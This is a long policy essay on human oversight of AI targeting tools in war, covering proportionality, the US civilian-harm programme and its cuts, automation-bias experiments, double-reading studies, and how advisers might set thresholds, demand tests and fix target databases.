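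In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argues that the law assumes a rational commander in control of the tools, whereas software shapes users' judgements without their noticing. In her example, the training data did not include the way a civilian with a disability walks. The system flags the civilian as a possible threat, the flag fits what the officer already expected, and nobody questions it. Greipl thinks safeguards at the moment of decision are unlikely to be enough, and wants them to cover a system's whole life, starting with the decision to buy it.

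Her argument also points to a weakness in the standard. Professional practice partly determines what counts as reasonable. If most staffs come to accept detections within seconds, it will be harder to call any one commander unreasonable for doing the same.

### Do numbers distort the judgement?

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that AI tools may reduce the proportionality assessment to a computation. The law requires a commander to weigh civilian lives against military advantage but gives no formula for doing so, so the commander has to judge each case in context. Software works with quantities, such as casualty estimates, blast radii and risk scores. As the pace of decisions rises, the commander may simply compare these numbers instead of making that judgement.

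Dorsey regards this as an old habit that AI makes worse. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. The cutoff only determines who decides, but people can easily start to read it as the number of deaths the law allows. The Israeli order that reportedly let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike shows that this can happen without AI.

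A single figure can also hide the fact that matters most. Imagine a warehouse that is empty nine days out of ten and holds 40 workers on the tenth. If a strike would kill everyone inside, the expected number of deaths is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.

A strike on a warehouse that holds either nobody or 40 people can have the same expected death toll, four, as a strike on a house where four people are always at home. If only strikes with more than five expected deaths need higher approval, neither of these does. An hour of watching the warehouse might show whether the strike would kill nobody or 40 people, but watching the house would not change the estimate. A commander who sees only the figure of four has no reason to ask for an hour of surveillance at the warehouse.

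The best reply to Dorsey begins by treating the prediction of civilian deaths as a separate, factual task, which a good model may do better than a tired officer. A command can also compare the predictions with what happened and correct them. Without the number on the screen, the commander would rely on a private guess that nobody can check. On this view, the fault in the warehouse case is that someone reduced the forecast to an average. The software could instead display "90 percent chance of no civilian deaths, 10 percent chance of forty", which would prompt the question a civilian-harm adviser should ask.

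Dorsey accepts part of this, since she grants that such tools can sometimes help protect civilians. The reply is convincing about prediction, but it does not address how to weigh deaths against military gain. No amount of strike data can establish that a truck is worth four deaths.

### How far experts disagree without AI

Dorsey's case also assumes that human judgement is sound until the numbers distort it. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested how consistent that judgement is. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public.

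Each participant read about two targets in an imaginary war, the enemy's main headquarters and a fairly small air base (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*). They were told that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who considered the target legitimate then gave the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept. They could also answer "none" or "almost any number", or say that they had no reasoned answer. The table covers the participants who named a number.

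| | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| US public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these officers would accept no more than 30 deaths and another quarter would accept 200 or more. Neither combat experience nor an academic's field made a real difference, but nationality did. The Americans tended to name higher numbers, and their answers varied more. The advice a commander gets may therefore depend a good deal on who is on duty.

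The experts did understand the principle, but they had no shared way to get from it to a number. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), an experiment on targeted killing with 331 lawyers and legal academics, also found that participants' judgements responded to the relevant facts.

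In a part of the study that bears directly on Dorsey's worry, some participants first had to consider an attack that would kill 30 civilians. Seeing this figure shifted the answers of the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect among the officers. A number may therefore sway advisers more than commanders, but this reading is tentative because the academics were scholars, not military lawyers, and 234 officers may have been too few to detect a modest effect. Officers also have far more reason to adjust their answers towards an AI estimate for a particular building than towards an arbitrary 30.

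Some of the disagreement probably arose because the scenarios were short. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who responded to the report, points out that participants may have had different ideas of how much military advantage the attack would bring. In a real headquarters they would have the same file and could argue about it. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later paper, nevertheless concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

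Amichai Cohen, another respondent, thinks the rule protects civilians through a process rather than through a search for the right number. The attacker has to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most, and investigate afterwards. He adds that international courts have never convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. In the few convictions involving proportionality, the attackers had also failed to take precautions.

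If Cohen is right, lawyers should spend less time on whether 50 deaths are too many, because their answer may be little better than a colleague's. They are more useful when they ask whether the strike could wait until night, whether a smaller weapon would do, and who last looked at the building. The staff can answer such questions, and the answers can expose an error in the software. The experiment doesn't support letting a machine decide whether the deaths are excessive either. A tool that gave every commander the same limit would make them agree, but the limit could still be wrong.

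### The US civilian-harm programme

Civilian-harm advisers do the practical work that Cohen describes, and the United States built the best-documented programme for them. In August 2021 a US missile strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives, seven of them children. According to ProPublica, that strike and a *New York Times* investigation of earlier ones led to the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022. The plan set 11 objectives and divided them into 133 actions, to be completed by the end of September 2025.

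The Pentagon opened the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023 as a hub for the work. It placed the first teams of advisers with Central Command, Africa Command and the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs many of the most sensitive raids. About 200 people worked on the programme at its height. The advisers were to map where civilians were, study past harm, and update the no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals.

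In February 2025, soon after the administration changed, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed to shrink or close the centre. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the policy behind it. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre to exist. Hegseth had still not announced a decision in April 2026, but officials had long since stopped holding steering meetings, ended the funding of a database on civilian harm, and moved or lost most of the staff.

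The centre had 40 people in January 2025, including contractors, and nine by the end of the year, according to its unreleased annual report, which The Intercept obtained. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said his team shrank from ten people to one. ProPublica's sources say the command later refilled "a handful" of those posts for the Iran campaign. Officials told The Intercept that the nine people who remain at the centre are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

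In a report on the programme published on 13 May, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had made real progress up to February 2025, with seven of the 11 objectives mostly complete (the report's appendix lists only six). By the end of September 2025 the Pentagon had not fully met any of them. The Inspector General warned that the department may therefore not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

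The report blames the cuts only in part. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action to an office until December 2024. Even then, some of the assignments were as vague as "combatant commands". The main text describes the database as on track for October 2025, but according to the appendix, users who tested it found it unusable. The programme would have been late and patchy even if the new administration had not been hostile to it.

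The plan called for standard terms for how certain an intelligence judgement is. According to the inspector general, the Joint Staff never set the level of confidence a commander needs before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had not required this. Either way, the gap matters particularly for AI, because a label reading "launcher, 92%" is of limited use to a commander who has no rule for whether 92 percent is enough. An adviser who objects that the evidence is too thin also has no agreed threshold to cite.

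The Pentagon denies that it is breaking the law. Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, said that it had appointed the senior official the law calls for and that the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, and wanted the centre and the policy to reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspector general did not accept this, because the law also sets duties for the official and the centre. The dispute was unresolved when the report came out.

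The Intercept (2026) quoted the centre's former chief of harm assessments, who called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. An article in Just Security questioned the independence of the inspector general's office, because the administration had dismissed the previous inspector general and the successor had ties to the administration. The article also said that many of the findings matched earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group. The findings are also awkward for the Pentagon, so the office is unlikely to have exaggerated them on the Pentagon's behalf.

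### Did the advisers reduce harm?

Nobody has shown this with numbers. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised the Pentagon to set goals and measures for the plan's effects. The Pentagon refused. Some officials working on the plan told the auditors that they did not know what would count as improvement.

Bryant, who worked with the three advisers embedded in the Joint Special Operations Command, described its commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, as "incredibly supportive". Bryant said Bradley ordered thorough reviews of strikes that had wrongly killed civilians and used the findings to require changes. General Dan Caine, who now chairs the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in writing before his confirmation that commanders saw "positive impacts". Former officials told ProPublica that the policies would almost certainly have saved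 lives over the following year.

Bryant lost his job in the cuts and now campaigns against them, so he is not neutral. Caine had less reason to exaggerate the programme's value, but he gave no example. Their testimony makes it plausible that advisers changed how at least one command worked. The number of civilians this saved is unknown. Critics of the programme argue that the law and existing targeting rules already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate, but they have not measured any such hesitation.

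Casualty figures from before and after the cuts can't settle the question. ProPublica reports 21 US strikes in Somalia in 2024, with 189 deaths, and at least 125 strikes with up to 359 deaths in the first year of the new administration. Total deaths nearly doubled, while deaths per strike fell from nine to about three. The loss of the advisers is an implausible explanation for that fall. Blaming it for the rise in total deaths, or for the 224 or more reported civilian deaths that Airwars recorded in Yemen, is also risky because the administration widened the categories of permitted targets and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes.

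A log of advisers' objections would have been a better measure than a count of deaths. Advisers could have recorded every proposed target they questioned, what the staff then found, and whether the commander dropped or changed the strike. A few hundred entries would have shown how often their doubts were justified. With such a log, commands that lost their teams early could also have been compared with those that kept them longer.

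Advisers' influence depends on the commander as well as on staff numbers. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. Bradley's advisers had influence largely because he wanted them to have it. Under a commander who regarded them as an obstacle, the same team would probably have had little effect, even with the same posts and the same map.

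### What powers AI officers have

AI officers are the newest of these advisers and have the least defined authority. In December 2025, the US Army created an officer specialism in AI and machine learning, coded 49B, to build, field and maintain AI systems for units. It is a technical career and, as publicly described, gives these officers no right to withdraw a tool or delay a strike.

These officers should be good at recognizing when a situation is beyond what a model can handle. They may also find it awkward to say so, because the Army will presumably judge them partly on how well they get AI into use. A specialist who has spent six months installing a targeting tool would find it hard to tell the commander not to use it this week. Lawyers face less of this pressure because their promotions don't depend on how many strikes they approve.

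Britain's post is much further from the battlefield. Under a 2024 directive on dependable AI, the main organisations within the Ministry of Defence appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for whether their organisation's AI work follows the ministry's ethical principles. These officers can press for better testing before a system reaches any headquarters, which could prevent a whole class of errors. But their role is governance, and they will not normally be with the staff when a particular target comes up for approval.

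The British arrangement makes an officer responsible for the system but gives them no role in the strike decision. Under the American one, experts work closer to units, without any formal say. A command that wanted both responsibility for the system and expertise close to units would need someone on the staff who knows the tool's test results, can see its logs, and can contact an authority outside the command that can restrict its use.

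## Whether a second person catches the machine's errors

An adviser reduces errors only by catching some that the commander would have missed. About 25 years ago, psychologists tested whether two people watching a computer notice more of its errors than one person does, and found that the second person made no measurable difference.

### Two people watching one computer

Skitka gave 144 students the same kind of simulated flights as in her experiment with eighty students, but this time 48 flew alone and 96 flew in two-person crews. The pilot in each crew steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other work. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

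On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than people working alone on either measure, as Skitka and her colleagues also reported in the published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000). If two people each missed 31 percent of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10 percent of the time, so a crew would miss about 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but it probably would have detected one that large.

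In a 2001 companion study with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and others found that trained crews still made these errors. Skitka notes that the study had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it didn't measure what a second pilot adds.

Later experiments suggest a reason. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews studies in which people checked the decisions of an automated chemical plant. People checked less with a partner than alone. In one study, two people together checked no more of the decisions than one person working alone.

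The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to make each person answer for the result. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported that holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, though careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way. But in 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

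*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the experimenters held accountable. Perhaps accountability helps students more than professional pilots because the pilots already feel responsible for the aircraft. If so, a formal reminder of accountability would add little for a commander who already takes approvals seriously.

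When pilots in the 1998 study described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember seeing expected warning signs that had not been there. If an adviser asks an analyst "Did you check the older images?", the analyst may therefore sincerely say yes and be wrong, so it is safer for the adviser to open the images.

### Why the adviser needs separate sources

In an example with invented numbers, a tool is wrong about 50 of 1,000 targets, and the commander misses 80 percent of those errors, or 40 of them.

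| Second check | Share of the 40 errors missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 |
| Adviser who uses separate sources | 30% | 12 |
| Adviser who reads the same screen | 90% | 36 |

The adviser who reads the same screen may be just as careful as the commander but catches a smaller share of the errors put before them. The commander has already caught the errors that looked wrong on that screen, so the 40 that remain are the ones that looked right. An adviser's overall record is therefore a poor guide to how much the adviser will add, which depends on the share of the commander's missed errors that the adviser also misses.

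Experience only partly protects people from a wrong AI suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they thought came from an AI. The very experienced radiologists were right 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. The inexperienced ones were right 79.7 and 19.8 percent of the time. An adviser who did as well as the very experienced group would still miss more than half of the machine's errors after seeing its suggestions. The experimenters had made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence in the system, and a run of correct suggestions would do the same in a real headquarters.

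*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller advantage for specialists. When an AI wrongly labelled examples of tutoring, experienced tutors got 66 percent of those cases wrong and lay people 75.5 percent.

Showing the adviser the tool's evidence without its conclusion may help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when people saw an incorrect AI judgement with its evidence and reasoning, their odds of answering correctly were less than half those of unaided people. People who saw the evidence without the judgement did not do significantly worse than unaided people, but their scores were slightly lower, so the evidence an AI selects may still mislead a little. In a headquarters, the adviser could get the images and intercepts on the truck but not the label "launcher, 92%".

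Two people can also make the same mistake without any software, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) combined individual cancer diagnoses into majority votes. People working without AI were right 67.8 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three would be right 75.6 percent of the time. The actual votes were right only 70.5 percent of the time, so voting produced about a third of the expected gain. Similarly, netting over a truck can hide it from both an analyst and an adviser who study the same photograph. An intercepted phone call or a report from someone in the street is more useful because whatever obscures the photograph doesn't affect it.

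In the same experiment, participants who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors than those without it, which is evidence against the idea that a shared tool always makes people err together. A good tool can correct mistakes that many people would otherwise make, but it becomes a problem for the second check when it is wrong.

### What second readers catch

Breast screening is a useful comparison because two people routinely read each image. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women. The first reader was either an AI or another radiologist, and the second reader could see the first reader's marks.

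Across 1,760 double readings, the first readers made 446 errors. The second readers corrected 213 of them, or 48 percent, and introduced 68 new ones. They did much better than Skitka's crews, perhaps because they were specialists with no other task. They dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms but found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it. A false alarm resembles a wrongly proposed target, because a second person has at least been asked to look at it. A missed cancer is more like a clinic missing from the map, which nobody has pointed out to the second person.

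The odds that a second reader would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from the AI. Telling second readers that the first reader was an AI also raised the share of readings they corrected, from 13.6 to 19.1 percent. This supports labelling AI-written intelligence. A label might have led someone to question the report on the Chinese ship sooner. But second readers may have corrected the AI more often partly because some of its errors were easy to spot. They corrected 63 percent of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits and only 21 percent of those about benign masses.

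Despite the extra scrutiny, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8 percent) than when a radiologist did (85.0 percent). The AI had raised more false alarms, and the second readers removed only some of them.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people who reviewed court cases with AI recommendations caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than either unaided people or the AI alone. They still accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided reviewers had judged correctly.

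A command short of people might use more software as the second check. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested panels of one, three and five AI advisers. Three advisers raised people's accuracy from about 71 to 74 percent on a task about incomes and from 64 to 68 percent on one about dating, but five gave no further improvement. Participants with three advisers felt less autonomous, and one said they changed their answer whenever all three disagreed with it. Changing the answer is sensible if the advisers make errors independently, but if they all draw on the same outdated database, their agreement is no better evidence than one adviser's answer.

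### How much time each target gets

A second check of any kind takes time. If a command processes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the average time available is

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × 1,440 ÷ 1,000.

Keeping five reviewers on duty around the clock takes ten people on 12-hour shifts. It gives each reviewer 7.2 minutes per target, compared with 43 seconds for one reviewer working a single shift. These figures do not account for meals, handovers or the hours when proposals arrive all at once.

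In seven minutes, an adviser can look at a public map and check the date of the last image, but probably can't get an answer from another agency. Spending 20 minutes on every target would require 14 reviewers on duty at once, or 28 people in two shifts. At the Iran campaign's average pace of about 340 targets a day, the same five reviewers would have 21 minutes per target.

### Three ways to use an adviser

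An adviser can judge each target before seeing the software's answer, review only some of the targets, or, on the commander's orders, argue against a proposal. The table extends the invented example to the first two methods, with five reviewers on duty who miss 30 percent of the errors they look for.

| Arrangement | Targets reviewed | Minutes each | Errors left of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement on every target | 1,000 | 7.2 | 12 |
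| Random sample | 100 | 72 | 37 |
| Riskiest fifth, if it contains 30 of the errors | 200 | 36 | 19 |

The first row probably flatters the full review, because an adviser with seven minutes will miss more than one with 36.

The best evidence on independent judgement is *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer and deepfake videos. It compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The second arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

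For targeting, however, the arrangement with separate judgements has a serious drawback, because it did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. People who saw wrong advice that contradicted their own view rejected it 80 percent of the time, but the tie-breakers rejected it in only 47 percent of disputes. The arrangement did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases and the tie-breakers usually confirmed its answer. That is a good trade when all errors are equally bad, but a wrongful strike is usually much worse than a missed truck.

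A command could keep the independent judgements but drop the majority vote, so that any disagreement would hold the strike until someone found new evidence. In Berger and colleagues' data, the person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in roughly six out of ten of those. At the same rates, a command with 1,000 targets would hold strikes on about 330, of which about 200 would be sound targets. A more accurate tool and well-trained advisers would lower that number, but the delay would still be considerable.

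Even this rule stops only the errors on which the adviser and the tool disagree. The AI was wrong in 23 percent of cases. In 10 percent of all cases, the first person had made the same mistake as the AI, so nobody took a second look. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* likewise concludes that arbitration of eye scans can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them.

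Wrong output from the software can also lead an adviser to abandon a correct first answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays, saw an AI's view and could then revise their answer. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The adviser should therefore write down an answer before looking at the output, and the commander should see that answer even if the adviser later changes it.

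Reviewing a random sample of targets stops few errors, but it lets advisers estimate how often the machine is wrong. If they find four bad targets in a sample of 100 from a list of 1,000, the true error rate is plausibly between 1 and 10 percent, which may be enough to make a commander slow down. The review itself causes almost no delay, since the other 900 targets go ahead without it.

Having advisers review the riskiest cases stops far more errors for the same work, provided someone can identify those cases. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of such arrangements, reports that some screening programmes let the AI decide how many people read each image. Relying on this alone would be dangerous in targeting, because the tool's most confident mistakes would never reach an adviser. It is safer to choose cases using plain facts, such as the age of the last image,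 the distance to the nearest home, or whether the file depends on a single source. A rule that sent every file with an old entry to an adviser could have picked out the school at Minab even if no one suspected a mistake.

There is less evidence for assigning someone to argue against the proposal. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), which presents an AI system that voices objections in a group, cites two experiments by Chiang and colleagues. In the first, groups assessing whether offenders would reoffend relied on AI advice more than individuals did, whether or not the advice was correct. In the second, a chatbot that argued against the AI's recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI more appropriately. Neither experiment involved a junior officer contradicting a general.

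A commander expects objections from someone ordered to object, so their value lies in the evidence that comes with them. Another of Skitka's experiments suggests that such evidence can influence decisions. Seventy students imagined an aircraft whose computer indicated a fault in one engine while its gauges indicated a fault in the other. The experimenters gave them each source's reliability as a percentage, and the students mostly followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Real commanders rarely have such precise figures. Still, a dissenter who shows the contrary image beside the tool's label, with a note on how far to trust each, gives the commander evidence that a general warning about AI would not.

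*The AI Colleague* describes a "two-challenge rule" used in hospitals, which requires a team member to raise a safety concern at least twice and then take it to someone more senior if nobody acknowledges it. A military command could adopt this rule, though its value would depend on the adviser's right to take concerns to the commander's superior.

Arguing for half an hour over each of 1,000 targets would keep 21 dissenters busy for 24 hours straight. Assigning a dissenter makes more sense for a few unusual decisions, such as boarding a Chinese ship, where someone ordered to argue against it would probably have asked to see the manifest.

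### When delay costs lives

The obvious objection to all of this is that a missile launcher may fire while an adviser is still looking at it. This is right about some targets, and the invented example shows roughly which ones. If the commander caught 10 of the 50 errors and approved everything else, there are 950 sound targets and 40 bad ones. An adviser with separate sources stops 28 of the bad ones. Let *q* be the share of sound targets that escape because of the delay, *L* the harm from each escape and *H* the harm from each wrongful strike. The check does more good than harm if

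28 × *H* > 950 × *q* × *L*.

If an escape and a wrongful strike are equally harmful, the check is worth making only if *q*, the share of sound targets that escape during it, is below about 3 percent. For mobile launchers, *q* could easily be 20 percent, and a wrongful strike would then have to be nearly seven times as harmful as an escape to justify the wait. For buildings, *q* is close to zero, because a warehouse or a naval base will usually still be there in an hour. Urgency is therefore a weak reason to skip the check for much of a planned target list.

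A command could therefore give fixed targets a full check days or weeks ahead and moving targets a short one. When a launcher is about to fire, the adviser may help most through a rule agreed beforehand, such as a list of places that nobody may strike without a second check.

*AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, published in Tech Policy Press, reports that AI help designed for quick answers led people to rely on it more over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors. If a command skips checks during a quiet month, its staff may have lost the habit of checking by the time the tool fails.

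### Whether the commander stops checking

The other objection is that an adviser gives the commander someone else to blame. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that military decision aids could weaken users' sense of responsibility. A human adviser could plausibly do the same, since people check less when they have a partner.

How much this matters depends on how independent the adviser is. Suppose a commander working alone would miss 80 percent of the tool's 50 errors, or 40, but relaxes when an adviser is present and misses 90 percent, or 45. If the adviser has separate sources and misses 30 percent of those 45, about 14 errors get through, far fewer than 40. If the adviser reads the same screen and misses 90 percent, about 41 get through. The command has then paid for an extra person and lost some time for a very slightly worse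 result, even though its records show two signatures on every strike.

The commander is less likely to relax if the two signatures mean different things. The adviser could sign for a stated check, such as "I looked at images from this week and found no sign of civilian use", and the commander could write a separate reason for approving the strike. If the adviser signs only "no objection", the commander can't tell whether the adviser looked at fresh images or just at the same screen.

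## How advisers can change the tool itself

An adviser who gets an AI tool changed may have to catch a recurring mistake only once, instead of every time it comes up in a review of individual targets. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), a study by the US defence research organisation CNA, sets out seven stages at which a military can protect civilians, from the mission's mandate to the lessons it learns afterwards. Pulling the trigger is only a small part of this process. An AI tool's output likewise depends on choices people make long before a target appears on the screen.

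### Moving the threshold

Many detection tools give each person or object a score, and the command acts on scores above a threshold. In an invented example, a tool scores 10,000 people, of whom 200 are real targets.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets found | 180 of 200 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 490 of 9,800 (5%) | 49 of 9,800 (0.5%) |
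| Names on the list | 670 | 169 |
| Share of the list that is right | 27% | 71% |

Suppose an adviser takes 20 minutes per name and spots 70 percent of the wrong ones. Reviewing the loose list takes 223 hours and leaves 147 wrong names. Switching to the strict setting leaves 49 wrong names before the adviser reviews any. If the adviser then reviews the shorter list, the work takes 56 hours and leaves about 15 wrong ones.

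The strict setting misses 60 real targets that the loose one finds, which may matter a great deal to the commander. But the loose setting also adds 441 wrong names, more than seven for each additional real target. That ratio is terrible for a list of people to strike, though it may be acceptable for a list of places to photograph again, where a mistake mostly wastes drone time. An adviser could therefore ask for two thresholds, a loose one for choosing where to look again and a strict one for nominating targets.

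To argue for a setting, the adviser needs to know what share of real targets the tool finds (*r*), what share of other people it wrongly flags (*f*), and what share of the population are real targets (*b*). The share of the list that is right is then

*r* × *b* ÷ [*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)].

People tend to forget about *b*. If only 50 of the 10,000 people are real targets, the strict setting gives 30 right names and about 50 wrong ones. The share of right names has fallen from 71 to 38 percent with the same software and setting. An intelligence or civilian-harm adviser who learns that most fighters have left a district has a good reason to ask for a stricter setting there.

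The biggest obstacle is probably the demand for targets. Intelligence officers said that the Israeli army loosened Lavender's cut-off when commanders wanted more names, whereas an adviser may be asking them to accept a shorter list. There is also a technical obstacle, because nobody knows how many targets a real population contains. The adviser has to estimate the number from a sample that comes from the relevant district and that people have checked carefully.

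### What the command orders, and how it tests it

Advisers can shape a tool most easily before anyone has built or bought it. Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military now uses its targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A developer given that requirement has good reason to set a low threshold for flagging targets and to measure success in targets per hour. An adviser could add other requirements to the contract, such as a limit on how many civilians the tool may wrongly flag, a date beside every piece of evidence, and a log of what each user saw.

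The adviser needs to know enough statistics to choose the right measure. In the threshold example, software that flagged nobody would classify 9,800 of 10,000 people correctly. It would satisfy a contract that demanded 95 percent accuracy, while the loose setting, at 94.9 percent, would narrowly fail. A useful contract would give separate figures for the share of real targets the software must find and the share of civilians it may flag.

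Lawyers can influence the tool at this stage. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, think this arguably covers AI systems that advise on going to war, although a lawyer can't settle the matter conclusively when nobody can fully predict what the system will do. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* makes the related argument that a command's duty to verify targets includes taking steps to make sure that any AI it uses in targeting is accurate and reliable. A lawyer who accepts that argument has grounds to ask for the test results before the command uses the system for targeting.

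Those results mean little unless the test conditions resemble those where the unit will fight. Test figures that became public in 2024 showed Maven's accuracy falling from about 60 percent to under 30 percent in bad conditions, according to Military Times. An overall score can hide a drop like this. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time in clear weather and 30 percent in snow. If 5 percent of the test images show snow, its overall score is about 78 percent. In a winter campaign where half the images show snow, it is right 55 percent of the time. An AI specialist should ask for a separate score for each condition and get the command to restrict the tool in those where it does badly.

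Exercises with few schools, markets or refugees are a poor substitute for such tests, because they can show that a tool is fast but not whether it mistakes civilians for fighters. The Pentagon's civilian-protection centre watched several large Army exercises and found a "ubiquitous gap" in how realistically they represented civilian life, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026).

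Testing also takes people and time, and a military in a hurry can cut both. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* calls for oversight throughout a system's purchase, training, refinement and deployment. 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) cites the same study for a claim that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office. The article is not very reliable, because it also wrongly states that the civilian-protection centre has closed. If the cut is as large as it reports, there may be nobody available to run a separate test in snow when an adviser asks for one.

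### Records, labels and protected sites

A database still listed the school in Minab as part of a military site, and better software would not have changed that entry. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, every target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and a particular agency or command has to keep the intelligence on that target current. To correct an entry, an adviser has to know who is responsible for it and what proof they will accept.

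An adviser may correctly identify an error without getting it fixed. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 recorded the change in a tool with no link to the official target database, and The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record. In the weeks before the war, the military reportedly added hundreds of new locations to its potential target lists, which left analysts with even more entries to check.

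An adviser in one headquarters can't repair that system, but could ask for a smaller change, the ability to attach a hold to a target's number. The hold would appear wherever anyone opened the file and stay until the responsible agency resolved it. The adviser would need permission only to record a doubt, not to rewrite the intelligence. Commanders may resist even this, because a careless adviser could freeze hundreds of valid targets. A time limit on each hold and a named person to decide it would reduce that risk.

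Advisers can also influence the labels a model learns from, which are the answers people attach to training examples, such as "launcher" or "fuel tanker". An adviser who knows the region can point out which civilian vehicles look like military ones and ask developers to add more examples of them to the training data. After retraining, the model should confuse the two less often, but this takes time and depends on analysts sending their corrections to the developers. 3DTested quotes the NGA's director as saying that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". If no analyst handles those products, developers will get fewer corrections.

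Advisers can change the tool more directly by adding to its list of protected sites. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, so adding a clinic to the list shows a warning to everyone who views that street. The adviser must know what is there now, because buildings change use. If 2 percent of buildings did so each year, about 13 percent would have changed after seven years, the age of the imagery for the Minab strike according to the *New York Times*. Staff may also take a building's absence from the list as proof that it is safe to strike, even though nobody may have checked it.

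Even a perfect list of buildings would not show where people are at a given time. A bus station may be crowded at eight in the morning and empty at midnight, and a school may become a shelter within a day. To give commanders a fuller picture, the civilian-protection centre developed a "civilian environment layer" for the map in Maven. It built on work by the Army's civil-affairs specialists and designed the layer for targeting, intelligence and planning staff as well as those who work on civilian harm. The centre sent an experienced artillery targeting technician to two corps exercises to adapt the layer for use with NATO allies, and another specialist adapted it for the larger regional headquarters.

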